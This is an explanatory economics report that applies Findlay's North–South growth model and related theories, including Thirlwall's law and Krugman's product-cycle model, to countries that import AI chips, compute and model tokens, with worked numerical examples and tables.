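# Imported AI compute and the North–South growth model

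## The question and the ideas it rests on

The North–South growth model is a theory in development economics about a region that has to buy its machinery from another region. Ronald Findlay, an economist at Columbia University, published it in 1980. In the model, the North makes capital goods, such as looms, tractors and generators, which firms buy to produce other things. The South makes none of these and pays for them with its exports. Findlay concluded that the South ends up growing at the North's rate, because the price of its exports falls whenever it grows faster. In this report, "the growth tie" refers to this result.

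Findlay built his model with the world after the Industrial Revolution in mind. Looking back on it in *The Trade-Development Nexus in Theory and History*, Findlay (2010) described a trade in which the South depended on the North much more than the North depended on the South. The North bought tea, coffee, cocoa and sugar, which it could have gone without, while the South bought equipment that its modern sector needed to produce those crops. Switching from crops to textiles or shoes does not necessarily end the dependence, he added, because a textile mill needs imported machines too.

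Trade in AI looks similar on the surface. Companies in a few countries make the specialised chips on which AI models run, and companies in even fewer countries train frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. Most other countries buy from them. If AI turns out to be as general a tool as machinery was, the buyers are in something like the position of Findlay's South, and their growth may depend on the sellers' growth. The question is whether it does. For AI, "North" means the leaders and "South" the importers, regardless of geography, so Australia is in the South. The North includes several countries, because American firms design most of the leading chips and a Taiwanese firm fabricates them using Dutch machines.

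### What a country buys when it buys AI

A country can import AI by buying chips, by renting them, or by paying for the output of somebody else's model.

Nvidia sells most of the chips, with AMD as a smaller rival and Huawei as the main Chinese supplier. The buyer might be a telecoms company, a university or a local cloud firm. It pays up front, puts the chips in a data centre, supplies the electricity, and owns an asset that works for several years. Buying chips this way comes closest to Findlay's model, because the chip is an ordinary capital good that adds to the importing country's capital stock.

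Renting means paying a cloud company for compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the typical sellers, and Alibaba is a large one in Asia. The customer pays by the hour or under a longer contract, and the cloud company still owns the chips. The chips may be abroad or in the importing country, so a data centre near Nairobi can be part of the North's capital.

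Paying per token is the lightest arrangement, because the firm acquires no equipment. A token is the small unit of text by which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google price the use of their models. A firm sends its documents or questions over the internet, gets the model's answer back, and pays for the tokens. Economists would class this as an intermediate input, like electricity, and not as a capital good. That matters for the comparison because Findlay's mechanism works through the South's stock of machines, and tokens do not accumulate into a stock.

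Open-weight models fall between these arrangements. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, and many of the best come from Chinese companies. Users avoid paying for tokens but still need to own or rent chips, so they depend on hardware makers instead of model makers.

### What the exports buy

Whichever way a country imports AI, it has to earn the money by selling something abroad. Its terms of trade determine how much AI it gets for a given amount of exports. In Findlay's two-good model, the terms of trade (θ) are the price of the South's export good in units of the North's good.

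Suppose the South exports coffee at $2,000 a tonne and the North sells machines at $10,000 each. A tonne of coffee then buys a fifth of a machine, so θ = 0.2, and a harvest of 1,000 tonnes buys 200 machines. If the price of coffee falls to $1,600, θ drops to 0.16 and the same harvest buys only 160 machines. If the South already has 2,000 machines and spends all its export income on new ones, its stock grows by 10 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second (ignoring wear and tear). The lower coffee price therefore slows the economy's growth even though the farmers work just as hard.

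The ratio also changes when the price of imports changes. If coffee stays at $2,000 and machines fall to $8,000, θ rises to 0.25 and the harvest buys 250 machines. An importer's terms of trade can therefore improve even when its export prices don't rise. This could happen with AI, since computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

When the South grows quickly, coffee prices fall because the North's demand for coffee grows more slowly than the supply. How much demand grows depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for a good rises when income rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of coffee is probably below one, since a household whose income doubles seldom drinks twice as much. Spending on software might well rise faster than income, which would put its elasticity above one. Findlay's basic model sets the elasticity at exactly one for both regions' goods. If the North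 grows by 3 per cent and the South by 5 per cent, the North's demand for coffee therefore rises by only 3 per cent at unchanged prices, and the South has more to sell than the North will buy.

### A North after Solow, a South after Lewis

Findlay combined two existing growth theories in his model, using Robert Solow's for the North and Arthur Lewis's for the South. The two theories give nearly opposite explanations of what makes an economy grow.

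Solow was trying to repair an older theory by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. They had worked out that an economy can grow steadily only if the share of income it saves equals its capital–output ratio multiplied by the growth rate of its labour force. If a country's capital is worth three years of output and its labour force grows by 3 per cent a year, it has to save exactly 9 per cent of its income. Solow (1987) recalled in *Growth Theory and After* that Harrod and Domar took all three numbers as given, so steady growth could happen only by luck. The theory also implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth by doubling its saving, which he found implausible.

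He solved the problem by letting the capital–output ratio vary. If the country saves 18 per cent of its output instead of 9, machines accumulate faster than workers. Because of diminishing returns, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Growth speeds up at first, then slows until capital is worth six years of output. At that point, saving 18 per cent is just enough to keep capital growing in line with the labour force. Growth is back at 3 per cent, but the country is permanently richer.

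The path on which it ends up is the steady state. An economy in a steady state still grows, but its growth rate no longer changes. On this path, growth comes from outside the theory. Solow (1956) identified it, in the absence of technical progress, with the growth of the labour force, n, and used Harrod's name for it, the "natural rate of growth". With technical progress that makes each worker more productive at a rate m, the natural rate of the North becomes

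g_N = n + m.

If the North's labour force grows by 1 per cent and its productivity by 2 per cent, its economy grows by 3 per cent, regardless of how much it saves or what happens in the South.

Solow's result rests on the distinction between a "level" effect, which raises output once, and a "growth" effect, which raises its long-run growth rate. Srinivasan (2001) draws this distinction in *Trade, development, and growth*. In one of his examples, a country opens to trade and can swap each unit of investment goods for more than one unit of consumption goods. At a rate of 1.2 to one, its steady-state consumption per worker is 20 per cent higher than without trade, but its long-run growth rate does not change. Imported AI could work the same way. If it made every office in a country 10 per cent more productive, the country would grow unusually fast while the offices were adopting it, and then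 return to its old rate. A few years of fast growth in an importing country are therefore weak evidence against the growth tie.

Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, wrote about countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where so many people crowd into small farms, petty trade, casual work and domestic service that some could leave without reducing output. He split such an economy into a capitalist sector, which uses machinery and other capital that people can produce, and a subsistence sector, which does not. To attract workers, capitalist employers have to pay more than people can earn in the subsistence sector, usually at least 30 per cent more by Lewis's estimate. They can then hire as many unskilled workers as they want without raising the wage.

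Growth then comes from reinvested profits. An employer sells the output, pays the fixed wage and keeps the rest. Profits invested in new machines create new jobs, and the new workers bring in more profit at the same wage. This continues until the surplus labour runs out. Findlay writes the growth rate of such a sector as s × r*, where s is the share of profits saved and r* is the return on capital at the fixed wage. If capital earns 20 per cent a year and its owners save half their profits, the sector grows by 10 per cent a year. Diminishing returns do not set in, because every new machine comes with new workers to run it. So as long as the surplus lasts, saving more does mean growing faster.

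The South, a Lewis economy, could set its own pace of growth if it made its own machines. Findlay added that it has to import them, so when its terms of trade fall, the same profits buy fewer machines. In the coffee example, this cut growth from 10 to 8 per cent. The South's growth therefore depends on the North, a Solow economy.

Lewis thought his assumption of unlimited labour was plainly wrong for the United Kingdom and north-western Europe, and many of today's AI importers are countries like these. A British or German firm that pays for tokens has no reserve of subsistence farmers to hire from. These countries therefore lack the surplus labour of Findlay's South, and any growth tie would have to come from the imported input alone. The theory fits poorer importers better, but Lewis's surplus consists of unskilled workers. He regarded a shortage of skilled workers as a temporary bottleneck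 that employers or governments would soon remove through training. A country short of engineers to run its data centres may face that shortage for many years.

### Equal growth, a fixed gap and a widening gap

People who worry that AI importers will be left behind may mean any of three different things: that importers will grow only as fast as the leaders, that the income gap between the two groups will stay the same, or that the gap will widen.

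If the North's total output is 100, the South's is 20, and both grow by 3 per cent a year, then after 24 years the North produces about 203 and the South about 41. The absolute difference has doubled, from 80 to more than 160, but the South still produces a fifth of what the North does. If the South had grown by 2 per cent instead, it would have reached 32, less than a sixth of the North's output. Here, the gap widens when the South's output falls as a share of the North's, so it widens in the second case but not in the first.

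In Findlay's model, the North and the South grow at the same rate in the long run, and the gap between their total outputs stays fixed. *North-South Trade and Uneven Development in a Classical Conventional Wage Share Growth* (Sasaki, 2018) summarises the long-run result as equal growth rates and constant terms of trade, which together keep the ratio of the two outputs constant in value. The model also implies that faster growth in the North raises growth in the South. This causal claim needs separate evidence, because two countries that never traded would also show a fixed gap if both happened to grow by 3 per cent. The link could benefit the South, since the model implies that if AI raises the natural rate of growth in the leading countries, growth in the importing countries will rise too.

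A widening gap in total output requires a further assumption. In the encyclopedia entry *North-South Models*, Dutt calls this uneven development, meaning a rise in the relative size of the North, and traces it to causes such as technological change and shifts in what consumers want. Unequal income elasticities can produce it. In the type of model that Brundage's *Uneven Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labor* builds on, the South's long-run growth rate equals the North's, multiplied by the North's income elasticity of demand for Southern goods and divided by the South's for Northern goods. If those elasticities are 0.8 and 1.2 and the North grows by 3 per cent, the South grows by 2 per cent. In Findlay's model both elasticities are one, so the two regions grow at the same rate.

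Brundage nevertheless writes that in Findlay's model the income gap "remains and may even grow". This holds if the gap is measured by income per head. Findlay himself says that the unlimited supply of labour rules out any sustained rise in the South's real wages or income per head. In the earlier example, the North's labour force grows by 1 per cent a year and its productivity by 2 per cent, so its output per worker about doubles in 35 years. The South's total output grows as fast as the North's, but only because the South employs nearly three times as many workers as at the start, each with the same output and wage as before. If Southern workers began on a quarter of the Northern wage, they now earn an eighth. Average income across the whole Southern population is harder to determine, since it also depends on how fast that population grows and how many people are still in the subsistence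 sector.

In Findlay's model, the gap per worker widens because of Lewis's fixed wage, not because of the imported machines. The model therefore cannot support a forecast that a rich AI importer with no surplus labour will fall behind. Such a forecast needs another source of divergence, such as unequal elasticities or technical progress that stays with the leaders.

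## Findlay's model: why the South's growth settles at the North's rate

Findlay set out the model in *The terms of trade and equilibrium growth in the world economy* (1980) and returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *Growth and development in trade models* (1984). The model has two regions, two goods and one relative price.

### The assumptions

The North makes a manufactured good that people can either consume or install as machinery. The South makes a good that people can only consume, such as coffee. Neither region makes the other's good (complete specialisation), so the South must import all its new machines.

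Dutt (1992), in *The NICs, Global Accumulation and Uneven Development*, used the same assumption about machines in a related model and called it extreme. In 1988, machinery and transport equipment made up 41 per cent of the goods exports of OECD countries, 38 per cent of South Korea's, 10 per cent of India's and 1 per cent of those of other low-income countries, excluding China. So the assumption was roughly right for the poorest countries but wrong for South Korea. Dutt's results need only a weaker version, in which the poorer regions cannot make some core set of essential investment goods.

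The North is a Solow economy with full employment, so its output grows at the natural rate, g_N. Findlay later wrote that it "grew under its own steam".

The model of the South covers only the modern sector, the plantations and mills that use machines, and leaves out subsistence farming. Employers hire from Lewis's reserve at a fixed wage, measured in coffee, until one more worker would add only as much coffee as the wage. What that worker adds depends on the number of machines per worker, so a fixed wage keeps that number constant however large the sector becomes, and every machine earns the same profit. That profit, in coffee per machine per year, is ρ. If a machine and its crew produce half a container of coffee a year and the crew's wages come to 0.3 containers, the owner keeps 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. The next thousand machines will also earn 0.2 each.

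ρ stays constant only if land is plentiful and the wage is fixed in coffee. If land were scarce, new plantations would move onto worse soil and each machine would earn less. The wage is fixed in coffee because Dutt's Southern workers consume only the Southern good. If they also bought Northern cloth, a fall in the price of coffee would force employers to pay more coffee to keep their workers' living standard unchanged, and ρ would fall along with the terms of trade. Southern growth would then react even more strongly to the terms of trade. It would still settle at the North's rate, but the formula below would need a ρ that varies.

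Three simpler assumptions complete the model. Owners save a share σ of their profits and spend it on machines, while workers save nothing. Trade balances every year, so the South cannot borrow to buy machines. Demand for each good rises in proportion to income. Findlay credits later authors with adding flows of capital and migrants between the regions.

### From one machine to a growth rate

One machine earns its owner ρ containers of coffee a year. The owner saves σρ of them and sells that coffee to the North, where each container buys θ machines. Each existing machine therefore pays for σρθ new ones a year. Ignoring wear and tear, the South's stock of machines grows at the rate

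g_S = σρθ.

Output and employment grow at the same rate, because each machine employs the same number of workers and produces the same amount. That rate is Lewis's growth rate multiplied by the number of machines that a unit of saving buys. If the imported machine were an AI chip, the same equation would give the growth rate of an importer's stock of chips.

With σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the savings from each machine come to 0.06 containers a year. The South grows by 6 per cent a year if a container buys one machine, 3 per cent if it buys half a machine, and 1.5 per cent if it buys a quarter.

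The terms of trade can stay constant only if the supply of coffee and the demand for it grow at the same rate. Northern demand grows with Northern income, at g_N, so in the steady state σρθ has to equal g_N. Solving for θ gives

θ* = g_N / (σρ).

If the North grows by 3 per cent, θ* = 0.03 / (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.5. Since the North sets the growth rate, the South's saving and profit determine only the price of its coffee.

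The same equation fixes the South's rate of profit. Measured in machines, a machine earns ρθ* a year, which equals g_N/σ, or 10 per cent in the example. This rate does not depend on the South's technology. If better plants raise ρ from 0.2 to 0.25, θ* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and a machine still earns 0.1 machines a year. Southern owners can consume more of their own coffee, but they cannot buy machines any faster than before.

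### How the terms of trade pull growth back

The derivation so far gives the price that the steady state requires, but doesn't explain why the actual price would move there. To explain that, we need only a simple model of demand. We assume that people in the North always spend 6 per cent of their income on coffee, whatever its price, and that the South spends all of its export earnings on machines. We measure Northern output in machines and start it at 100 a year.

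Northerners then spend the equivalent of 6 machines on coffee. If the South has 200 machines, its owners earn 40 containers of coffee, save 12 and sell them for 6 machines, or half a machine each. The South's stock of machines and the North's income both grow by 3 per cent. The next year, the South sells 3 per cent more coffee and the North spends 3 per cent more on it, so the price stays the same.

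Now let the South start with only 100 machines. Its owners save 6 containers and the North still spends 6, so a container fetches a whole machine, and the South grows by 6 per cent. The following year it has 106 machines and offers 6.36 containers, but Northern spending has risen only to 6.18. The price slips to 0.97, and growth slips to 5.8 per cent. This goes on for as long as coffee exports grow faster than the North's spending on them:

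| Year | North's output | South's machines | Machines per container (θ) | South's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 6.0% |
| 24 | 203 | 307 | 0.66 | 4.0% |
| 48 | 413 | 726 | 0.57 | 3.4% |
| 96 | 1,708 | 3,315 | 0.52 | 3.1% |
| Long run | – | – | 0.50 | 3.0% |

In Findlay's model the South can grow faster than the North, and in the table it does so for a century, although summaries often claim it never can. The model ties only the South's long-run growth rate to the North's. A South that starts small has a long way to go before it settles at that rate, and it covers half the remaining distance each time the North's output doubles, which takes about 23 years at 3 per cent growth and 70 years at 1 per cent. Twenty years of fast growth in one importing country would therefore fit the model quite well.

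The adjustment also works in the other direction. With 300 machines, the South would offer 18 containers for the North's 6 machines, at a price of 0.33, and would grow by only 2 per cent. Coffee would then become scarcer relative to Northern income, so its price and Southern growth would recover.

In the table, the South's output is worth half of Northern output in both year 0 and year 48. Each machine yields half a container, so in year 0 the South produces 50 containers, worth 50 machines. In year 48 it produces about 363 containers at 0.57 machines each, worth 207 machines. The South outgrows the North in coffee and in machines, but the value of its output gains no ground because the price of coffee falls exactly as fast as its relative volume rises. The two offset exactly because of the demand rule. If Northerners spent more in total on coffee as it got cheaper, the South would gain some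 ground. Even so, comparisons at constant prices and at current prices can give opposite answers about whether a country is catching up.

The table also assumes that the South never runs out of surplus workers. Suppose the modern sector employs a fifth of the South's workforce at the start, and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year. Along the path in the table, the sector would employ everybody after a little more than fifty years, when the South was still growing at over 3.3 per cent. From then on wages would rise, ρ would no longer be constant, and the formula for θ* would stop applying. A successful South may therefore stop fitting Findlay's model before it reaches the steady state. With a larger reserve of workers or a slower start, it would get closer to the steady state before that happened.

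Molana and Vines (1989), in *North-South Growth and the Terms of Trade*, built a variant in which both regions have surplus labour at a given real wage. After a disturbance, the terms of trade in their model can overshoot their long-run value or approach it in cycles, and the adjustment may be unstable. The path in the coffee example is smooth because only the size of the South relative to the North has to adjust.

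### What saving, Northern growth and demand each change

Suppose Southern owners save 40 per cent of their profits instead of 30. A Lewis economy that made its own machines would grow a third faster. In Findlay's model, θ* falls to 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.375, and long-run growth stays at 3 per cent. With 200 machines, the owners now save 16 containers instead of 12, but Northerners still spend 6 machines' worth on coffee, so the price per container falls and the 16 containers buy the same 6 machines that 12 did before.

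In this example growth does not rise even for a year, but that result also depends on the demand rule. If the owners had been importing cars as well as machines, saving more would have shifted some export earnings from cars to machines, and the South would have grown faster for a while and ended up larger. Its growth would still have returned to 3 per cent, and its terms of trade would still have ended at 0.375.

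A change in Northern growth carries over to the South. If g_N doubles to 6 per cent, θ* doubles to 1 and Southern growth eventually doubles to 6 per cent. At first, the South still has 200 machines for every 100 units of Northern output and still grows by 3 per cent, so it falls behind in machines. Northern spending on coffee then grows faster than the supply, which raises the price, and after twelve years the South is growing by 4 per cent. So if AI raised growth in the leading countries, importers could fall behind in volume for a time and still grow equally fast later.

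Now suppose Northerners start spending 9 per cent of their income on coffee instead of 6. The price jumps to 0.75 and Southern growth to 4.5 per cent. The faster growth brings more machines and more coffee, which pushes the price back down to 0.5. Demand for the South's product has risen permanently by half, but the long-run price and growth rate have not changed. The South is now larger relative to the North, with 300 machines for every 100 units of Northern output.

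The steady states compare as follows, with the last two columns giving the South's size per 100 units of Northern output:

| Case | θ* | South's growth | Southern machines | Value of Southern output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 3% | 200 | 50 |
| Southern saving rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.375 | 3% | 200 | 37.5 |
| Northern growth rises from 3% to 6% | 1.0 | 6% | 100 | 50 |
| Northern spending on coffee rises from 6% to 9% | 0.5 | 3% | 300 | 75 |

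In the example, the ratio of Southern machines to Northern output equals the share of income that Northerners spend on coffee divided by their growth rate, or 0.06 / 0.03 = 2 in the starting case. Findlay's equation for θ* contains no demand term, so in the long run demand can affect only the South's size relative to the North's. Exporting something that Northerners want more of would not raise a Southern country's long-run growth rate, but it could make its economy 50% larger relative to the North's. On these numbers, saving more would cut the value of its output by a quarter.

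The thriftier South produces as much coffee as before, so its workers lose nothing as long as they consume only coffee. The South loses on what it buys from abroad, while Northern coffee drinkers gain because they get a third more coffee for the same money.

### The North buys from the South too

The South's growth is tied to the North's because Southern production needs Northern machines, while Northern production needs nothing from the South. Northern consumers buy Southern coffee, and their spending pays for every machine the South installs. If all shipping between the regions stopped, Northern households would lose their coffee, but Northern factories would keep running and output would still grow by 3 per cent. The South would get no new machines, and its growth would stop.

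Whether the North only consumes the South's good or also uses it in production makes a large difference. Sasaki (2008), in *North-South Asymmetry in Returns to Scale, Uneven Development, and the Population Puzzle*, started from a model by Patrick Conway and William Darity in which the North imports Southern goods only to consume them. In that model, the growth of the North's capital depends only on Northern conditions, while the growth of the South's capital depends on conditions in both regions. Sasaki changed the model so that Northern firms also need the Southern good as an input. The growth of capital in each region then depends on population growth in both.

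In Sasaki's formula, if labour has a weight of 0.5 in Southern production and land a weight of 0.25, one extra percentage point of population growth in the South adds about two-thirds of a point to capital growth in both the North and the South. More Southern workers produce more of the input, which makes it cheaper and lets Northern firms produce and invest more.

The two capital stocks still grow at the same rate in the long run. Equal growth therefore does not prove that dependence runs one way, because it also occurs in a model where each region depends on the other. Telling the two cases apart requires checking how the North responds to a change in the South. In Findlay's model, Northern growth does not change.

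### The same result with other wages and another North

Findlay's model combines a Solow North with a Lewis South. Dutt keeps the Lewis South but changes how the North grows. Northern workers are available without limit at a given money wage, and Northern factories have spare capacity, so output there depends on demand and growth depends on how much firms plan to invest. In that model, too, the growth rate of Southern capital equals the share of profits saved, times profit per unit of capital, times the terms of trade. The equation g_S = σρθ therefore doesn't depend on what drives growth in the North.

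Darity (1990), in *The Fundamental Determinants of the Terms of Trade Reconsidered*, examined Findlay's long-run equilibrium with Northern economies of this kind. In one version, following the economist Michał Kalecki, Northern firms set prices by adding a markup to their costs. Darity found that the long-run terms of trade do not depend on the markup, so a higher one does not make machines permanently more expensive for the South. This fits the formula θ* = g_N/(σρ), which includes the North only through its growth rate. A higher markup can therefore matter in the long run only if it changes Northern growth. Darity's result holds when growth rates are equal across regions. When capital also moves between regions until profit rates are equal, he showed that a North that raises its markup may end up with worse terms of trade.

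Sasaki's 2018 model replaces the fixed wage with a constant division of income between workers and owners in each region. In his numerical example, workers receive 1.375 times as much as owners, or about 58 per cent of income, and owners save half of their profits. Machines and workers combine in fixed proportions. The North makes only investment goods and the South only consumption goods.

At the start of trade the South has four units of capital for each Northern unit. It grows by 19.7 per cent per period and the North by 21.1 per cent. These rates are unrealistically high, but only their relation matters. Since the South grows more slowly, its goods become scarcer. The price of investment goods in consumption goods, which Sasaki quotes, falls from 0.627 to 0.588. The South's terms of trade, θ, are the inverse of this price, so they rise from about 1.59 to 1.70. The South's growth rises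 with them and settles at 21.1 per cent, the rate at which the North grows throughout.

Findlay's formula gives the same long-run price. In the example, a unit of Southern capital produces 0.588 units of the consumption good and owners keep 42 per cent of that, so ρ is about 0.248. With σ = 0.5 and g_N = 0.211, θ* is 1.70. Sasaki also shows algebraically that the steady state is stable, since the South slows down when it grows faster than the North and speeds up when it grows more slowly. As in the coffee example, the saving rate of Southern owners has no effect on Southern growth, even in the short run, because if they save more, machines become more expensive in the same proportion.

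In the South, though, Sasaki's assumption is closer to Findlay's than it looks. When machines and workers combine in fixed proportions and workers get a constant share of what they produce, each worker's wage in consumption goods is also constant. In the numerical example it is 0.116 at the start of trade and in the long run. The model therefore has Lewis's fixed wage without needing surplus farmers who would take a job at that wage. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to richer importers, where the division of income is fairly stable and there is no subsistence sector. It does not apply to a country where wages rise with productivity and firms respond by using more machines per worker, because ρ would then change.

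The two models differ more in how they treat the North. In Sasaki's model, the North's growth depends on how much its capital owners save and how productive their capital is, because there is no shortage of workers to limit it. If the owners saved more, both regions would grow faster in the long run. In Findlay's model, the same change would make the North richer but leave long-run growth in both regions unchanged. In both models, the South's long-run growth follows the North's.

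In Sasaki's model, the North and South grow at the same rate when the North specialises in investment goods and the South in consumption goods from the outset. If each region must also gain from this specialisation, the two can keep growing at different rates.

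## Growth theories that change one assumption of the model

### A ceiling and a floor for the terms of trade

In Findlay's model, the North never makes its own coffee and the South never makes its own machines, whatever the price of coffee. Sasaki's 2018 model allows this specialisation only when both regions gain from it. In his example, before trade, when each region makes both goods, a unit of the consumption good is worth 2 machines in the North and 1.46 in the South. Once the regions trade, θ has to stay between these two numbers. Above 2, the North would do better to make its own consumption goods, and below 1.46, the South would do better to make its own machines.

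In the case with equal growth, θ starts at 1.59 and settles at 1.70, so it reaches neither limit. Sasaki then changed only the amount of capital the South needs to make a unit of the consumption good, from 1.7 units to 2.1. Each Southern machine now earns less, and θ would have to reach 2.10 for the South to keep up with the North. It stops at 2, because at that price the North starts making consumption goods itself. The South then grows by 20.1 per cent per period and the North by 21.1 per cent.

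These are the growth rates at the moment θ reaches the ceiling. If the South grows more slowly than the North, it supplies a shrinking share of the world's consumption goods, so the North has to make more of them and is no longer fully specialised. The North's growth rate may then change, while the South's stays the same because σρθ is constant once θ is at the ceiling.

Trade still narrows the growth gap in this example, since without it the North would grow by 25 per cent and the South by 14.7 per cent. But it lowers the Southern wage from 0.125 to 0.116 units of the consumption good, while the Northern wage rises from 0.25 to 0.289. In the case with equal growth, the Northern wage goes from twice the Southern wage to nearly three times.

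Sasaki contrasts his result with an earlier one by P.-S. Ho (1997), who held real wages fixed in both regions and assumed that the North was more productive in every industry. In Ho's model the regions' growth rates differ at every price at which both would trade, and trade can widen the gap.

The lower limit on θ can help the South. Suppose that in the coffee example the South could make its own machines once a container traded for fewer than 0.4 of them. If its owners saved 40 per cent of their profits, θ* would be 0.375 by Findlay's formula, but θ would not fall below 0.4. The South would then grow by 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 3.2 per cent, while the North would still grow by 3 per cent. So a South that saves enough and is nearly able to make machines can grow faster than the North permanently.

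How much the ceiling matters depends on what the South sells. Growing coffee in the North would be very expensive, so θ can rise a long way before it reaches the ceiling. A country that exports bookkeeping or call-centre work probably faces a much lower ceiling, because Northern firms can already do this work at home.

### Demand that grows faster or slower than income

The coffee example assumed that Northerners always spend the same share of their income on coffee. Now suppose that their income elasticity of demand for it is ε. At unchanged prices, demand then grows at the rate ε·g_N instead of g_N, so the steady-state condition becomes

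σρθ* = ε·g_N,

which means that the South's long-run growth rate is ε·g_N and its terms of trade settle at ε·g_N/(σρ).

If the North grows by 3 per cent and ε is 0.8, the South grows by 2.4 per cent and θ* is 0.4. If ε is 1.2, the South grows by 3.6 per cent and θ* is 0.6. If Southern output starts out worth 50 per cent of Northern output, after 48 years it would be worth about 38 per cent in the first case and 66 per cent in the second. A one-off jump in Northern spending on coffee, from 6 to 9 per cent of income, made the South larger without changing its long-run growth. An elasticity above one raises growth because the share of Northern income spent on Southern goods keeps rising. That share can't rise for ever, but at ε = 1.2 it would take about 120 years to double.

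Economists know a more general version of this formula as Thirlwall's law, after Anthony Thirlwall, who published it in 1979. It gives the fastest growth rate that a country can sustain as

y = ε·z/π,

where z is the growth of world income, ε is the income elasticity of world demand for the country's exports, and π is the income elasticity of the country's own demand for imports. Findlay's South imports only machines, and in the steady state it needs them in proportion to its output, so π is 1 and the formula reduces to ε·g_N.

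In Findlay's model, the price of coffee adjusts. Thirlwall assumes that relative prices change little over the long run and that output adjusts instead. *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model* (McCombie, 2011) explains that a country growing faster than the rate given by Thirlwall's law runs up foreign debt until lenders lose confidence, and then has to slow down.

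In Thirlwall's original comparison of advanced countries after the war, the rank correlation between predicted and actual growth was above 0.75. Britain's export elasticity in those years was about 1.0 and Japan's was 3.6, and between 1951 and 1973 Britain grew by 2.7 per cent a year and Japan by 9.5 per cent. Béla Balassa calculated that both elasticities would have been about 2.0 if each country had kept its share of every one of its export markets, so the two countries' mixes of goods were about equally favourable. McCombie attributes the difference between the actual elasticities to quality, distribution and other things that make customers choose one supplier over another at the same price. Moving from coffee to software therefore does not guarantee a country an elasticity above one.

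The main objection to the law is that it is close to an identity. For example, a country's exports and imports might both grow by 6 per cent a year while world income grows by 4 per cent and its own by 3 per cent. If we define ε as export growth divided by world income growth, it is 1.5. If we define π as import growth divided by the country's own income growth, it is 2. The law then gives growth of 1.5 × 4 / 2 = 3 per cent, the number we started from. It would also give the actual growth rate of any other country with balanced trade, whatever made that country grow.

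McCombie raised this objection in 1981 and later answered it. Economists estimate the elasticities with regressions that explain exports and imports by income and relative prices together, rather than calculating them by division. If trade adjusted through prices, the price terms should be large and the income terms small, but most studies find the opposite. The estimates could have gone the other way, so the result isn't true by definition.

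In *Thirlwall's law is not a tautology, but some empirical tests of it nearly are*, Robert Blecker accepted that the law has content but showed that one common way of testing it can reproduce the identity almost exactly. He found this problem in US data but not in Mexican data. McCombie (2023) replied that Blecker had misunderstood the tests, and that Blecker's alternative model for Mexico misspecified the demand for imports and gave about the same result anyway. In *On empirical tests of Thirlwall's law* (2023), Blecker conceded that his argument applies only when the estimated equations amount to regressions through the origin, but maintained that comparing predicted with actual growth does not directly test how an economy adjusts. Podkaminer's *"Thirlwall's Law" reconsidered* used a different method on 59 countries from 1960 to 2012 and concluded that the law may fail for most of them.

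The identity objection doesn't apply to the formula ε·g_N itself, because in the model ε describes Northern tastes, and the South's growth follows from it. But estimates of ε from past exports can be misleading. A country whose firms became more productive would export more and would appear to face a high income elasticity, although its growth came from the supply side. The economist Paul Krugman proposed an explanation of this kind in 1989. A forecast that AI importers will grow slowly because their exports have had low elasticities could therefore reverse cause and effect.

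### Goods that move from North to South

In Findlay's model, the South can improve its plantations but never learns to make what the North makes. *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) links the two regions through such learning and has no machines. One worker makes one unit of any good that the worker's region knows how to make. The North keeps inventing new goods, so the number of goods in the world grows at the rate i. Each year the South learns to make a fraction t of the goods that only the North can make, so a new good is made only in the North for 1/t years on average.

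The North alone can make n_N goods, and the South makes n_S. In the steady state, the number of Southern goods also has to grow at the rate i. The South learns t·n_N goods a year, so t·n_N = i·n_S, and the ratio of Northern to Southern goods is i/t. The North's share of all goods is therefore i/(i + t), as Grossman and Helpman (1989) summarise the result in *Endogenous Product Cycles*.

Wages follow from the demand for these goods. If the North has many goods to itself, consumers spread their spending over many things that only Northern workers can make, and Northern wages rise. If the South has many workers, it produces a lot of each of its goods, and their price falls. Writing η for the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which relative demand for a good rises when its relative price falls by 1 per cent, and L for the number of workers, the wage ratio is

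w_N / w_S = [(i / t) × (L_S / L_N)]^(1/η).

The formula holds as long as it gives a ratio of Northern to Southern wages above one. Otherwise, the North would start making old goods too.

The table uses η = 2 and a South with four times as many workers as the North. Consumers in the model value variety, and when η is 2, real wages grow at the rate new goods appear.

| Invention rate (i) | Transfer rate (t) | Average wait for a new good | Northern wage as a multiple of the Southern | Growth of real wages, both regions |
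|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 100 years | 3.5 | 3% |
| 3% | 3% | 33 years | 2.0 | 3% |
| 3% | 6% | 17 years | 1.4 | 3% |
| 6% | 3% | 33 years | 2.8 | 6% |

The first three rows differ only in how quickly the South learns, which affects how much poorer Southern workers are but not how fast their wages grow in the long run. In the last row the North invents twice as fast, so wages in both regions grow twice as fast, but the Northern wage rises from 2 to 2.8 times the Southern one and stays there. Faster progress in AI could therefore leave importers' wages further behind the North's while making them grow faster.

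All this depends on t being above zero. If the South never learned anything, its list of goods would stay the same while the North's grew by 3 per cent a year. Northern real wages would eventually grow by 3 per cent a year and Southern ones by 1.5 per cent, so the gap would keep widening. Southern wages would grow because the South's few goods would exchange for more and more Northern ones. Feenstra (1996), in *Trade and uneven growth*, makes the same point about a broader class of models. In many of them, trade makes growth rates converge only because the models assume that knowledge spreads at the same time. Without that assumption, trade in goods can make growth rates diverge.

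Krugman took i and t as given, whereas Grossman and Helpman let firms decide how much to invent and copy. Both activities use labour, and a firm undertakes them only if it expects the profits to cover the cost. A Northern firm must also consider the risk that a Southern firm will copy its product and take its market. A larger Southern workforce lowers the South's relative wage in Krugman's model but raises it in Grossman and Helpman's, because the resulting changes in invention and copying outweigh the effect of having more workers to employ.

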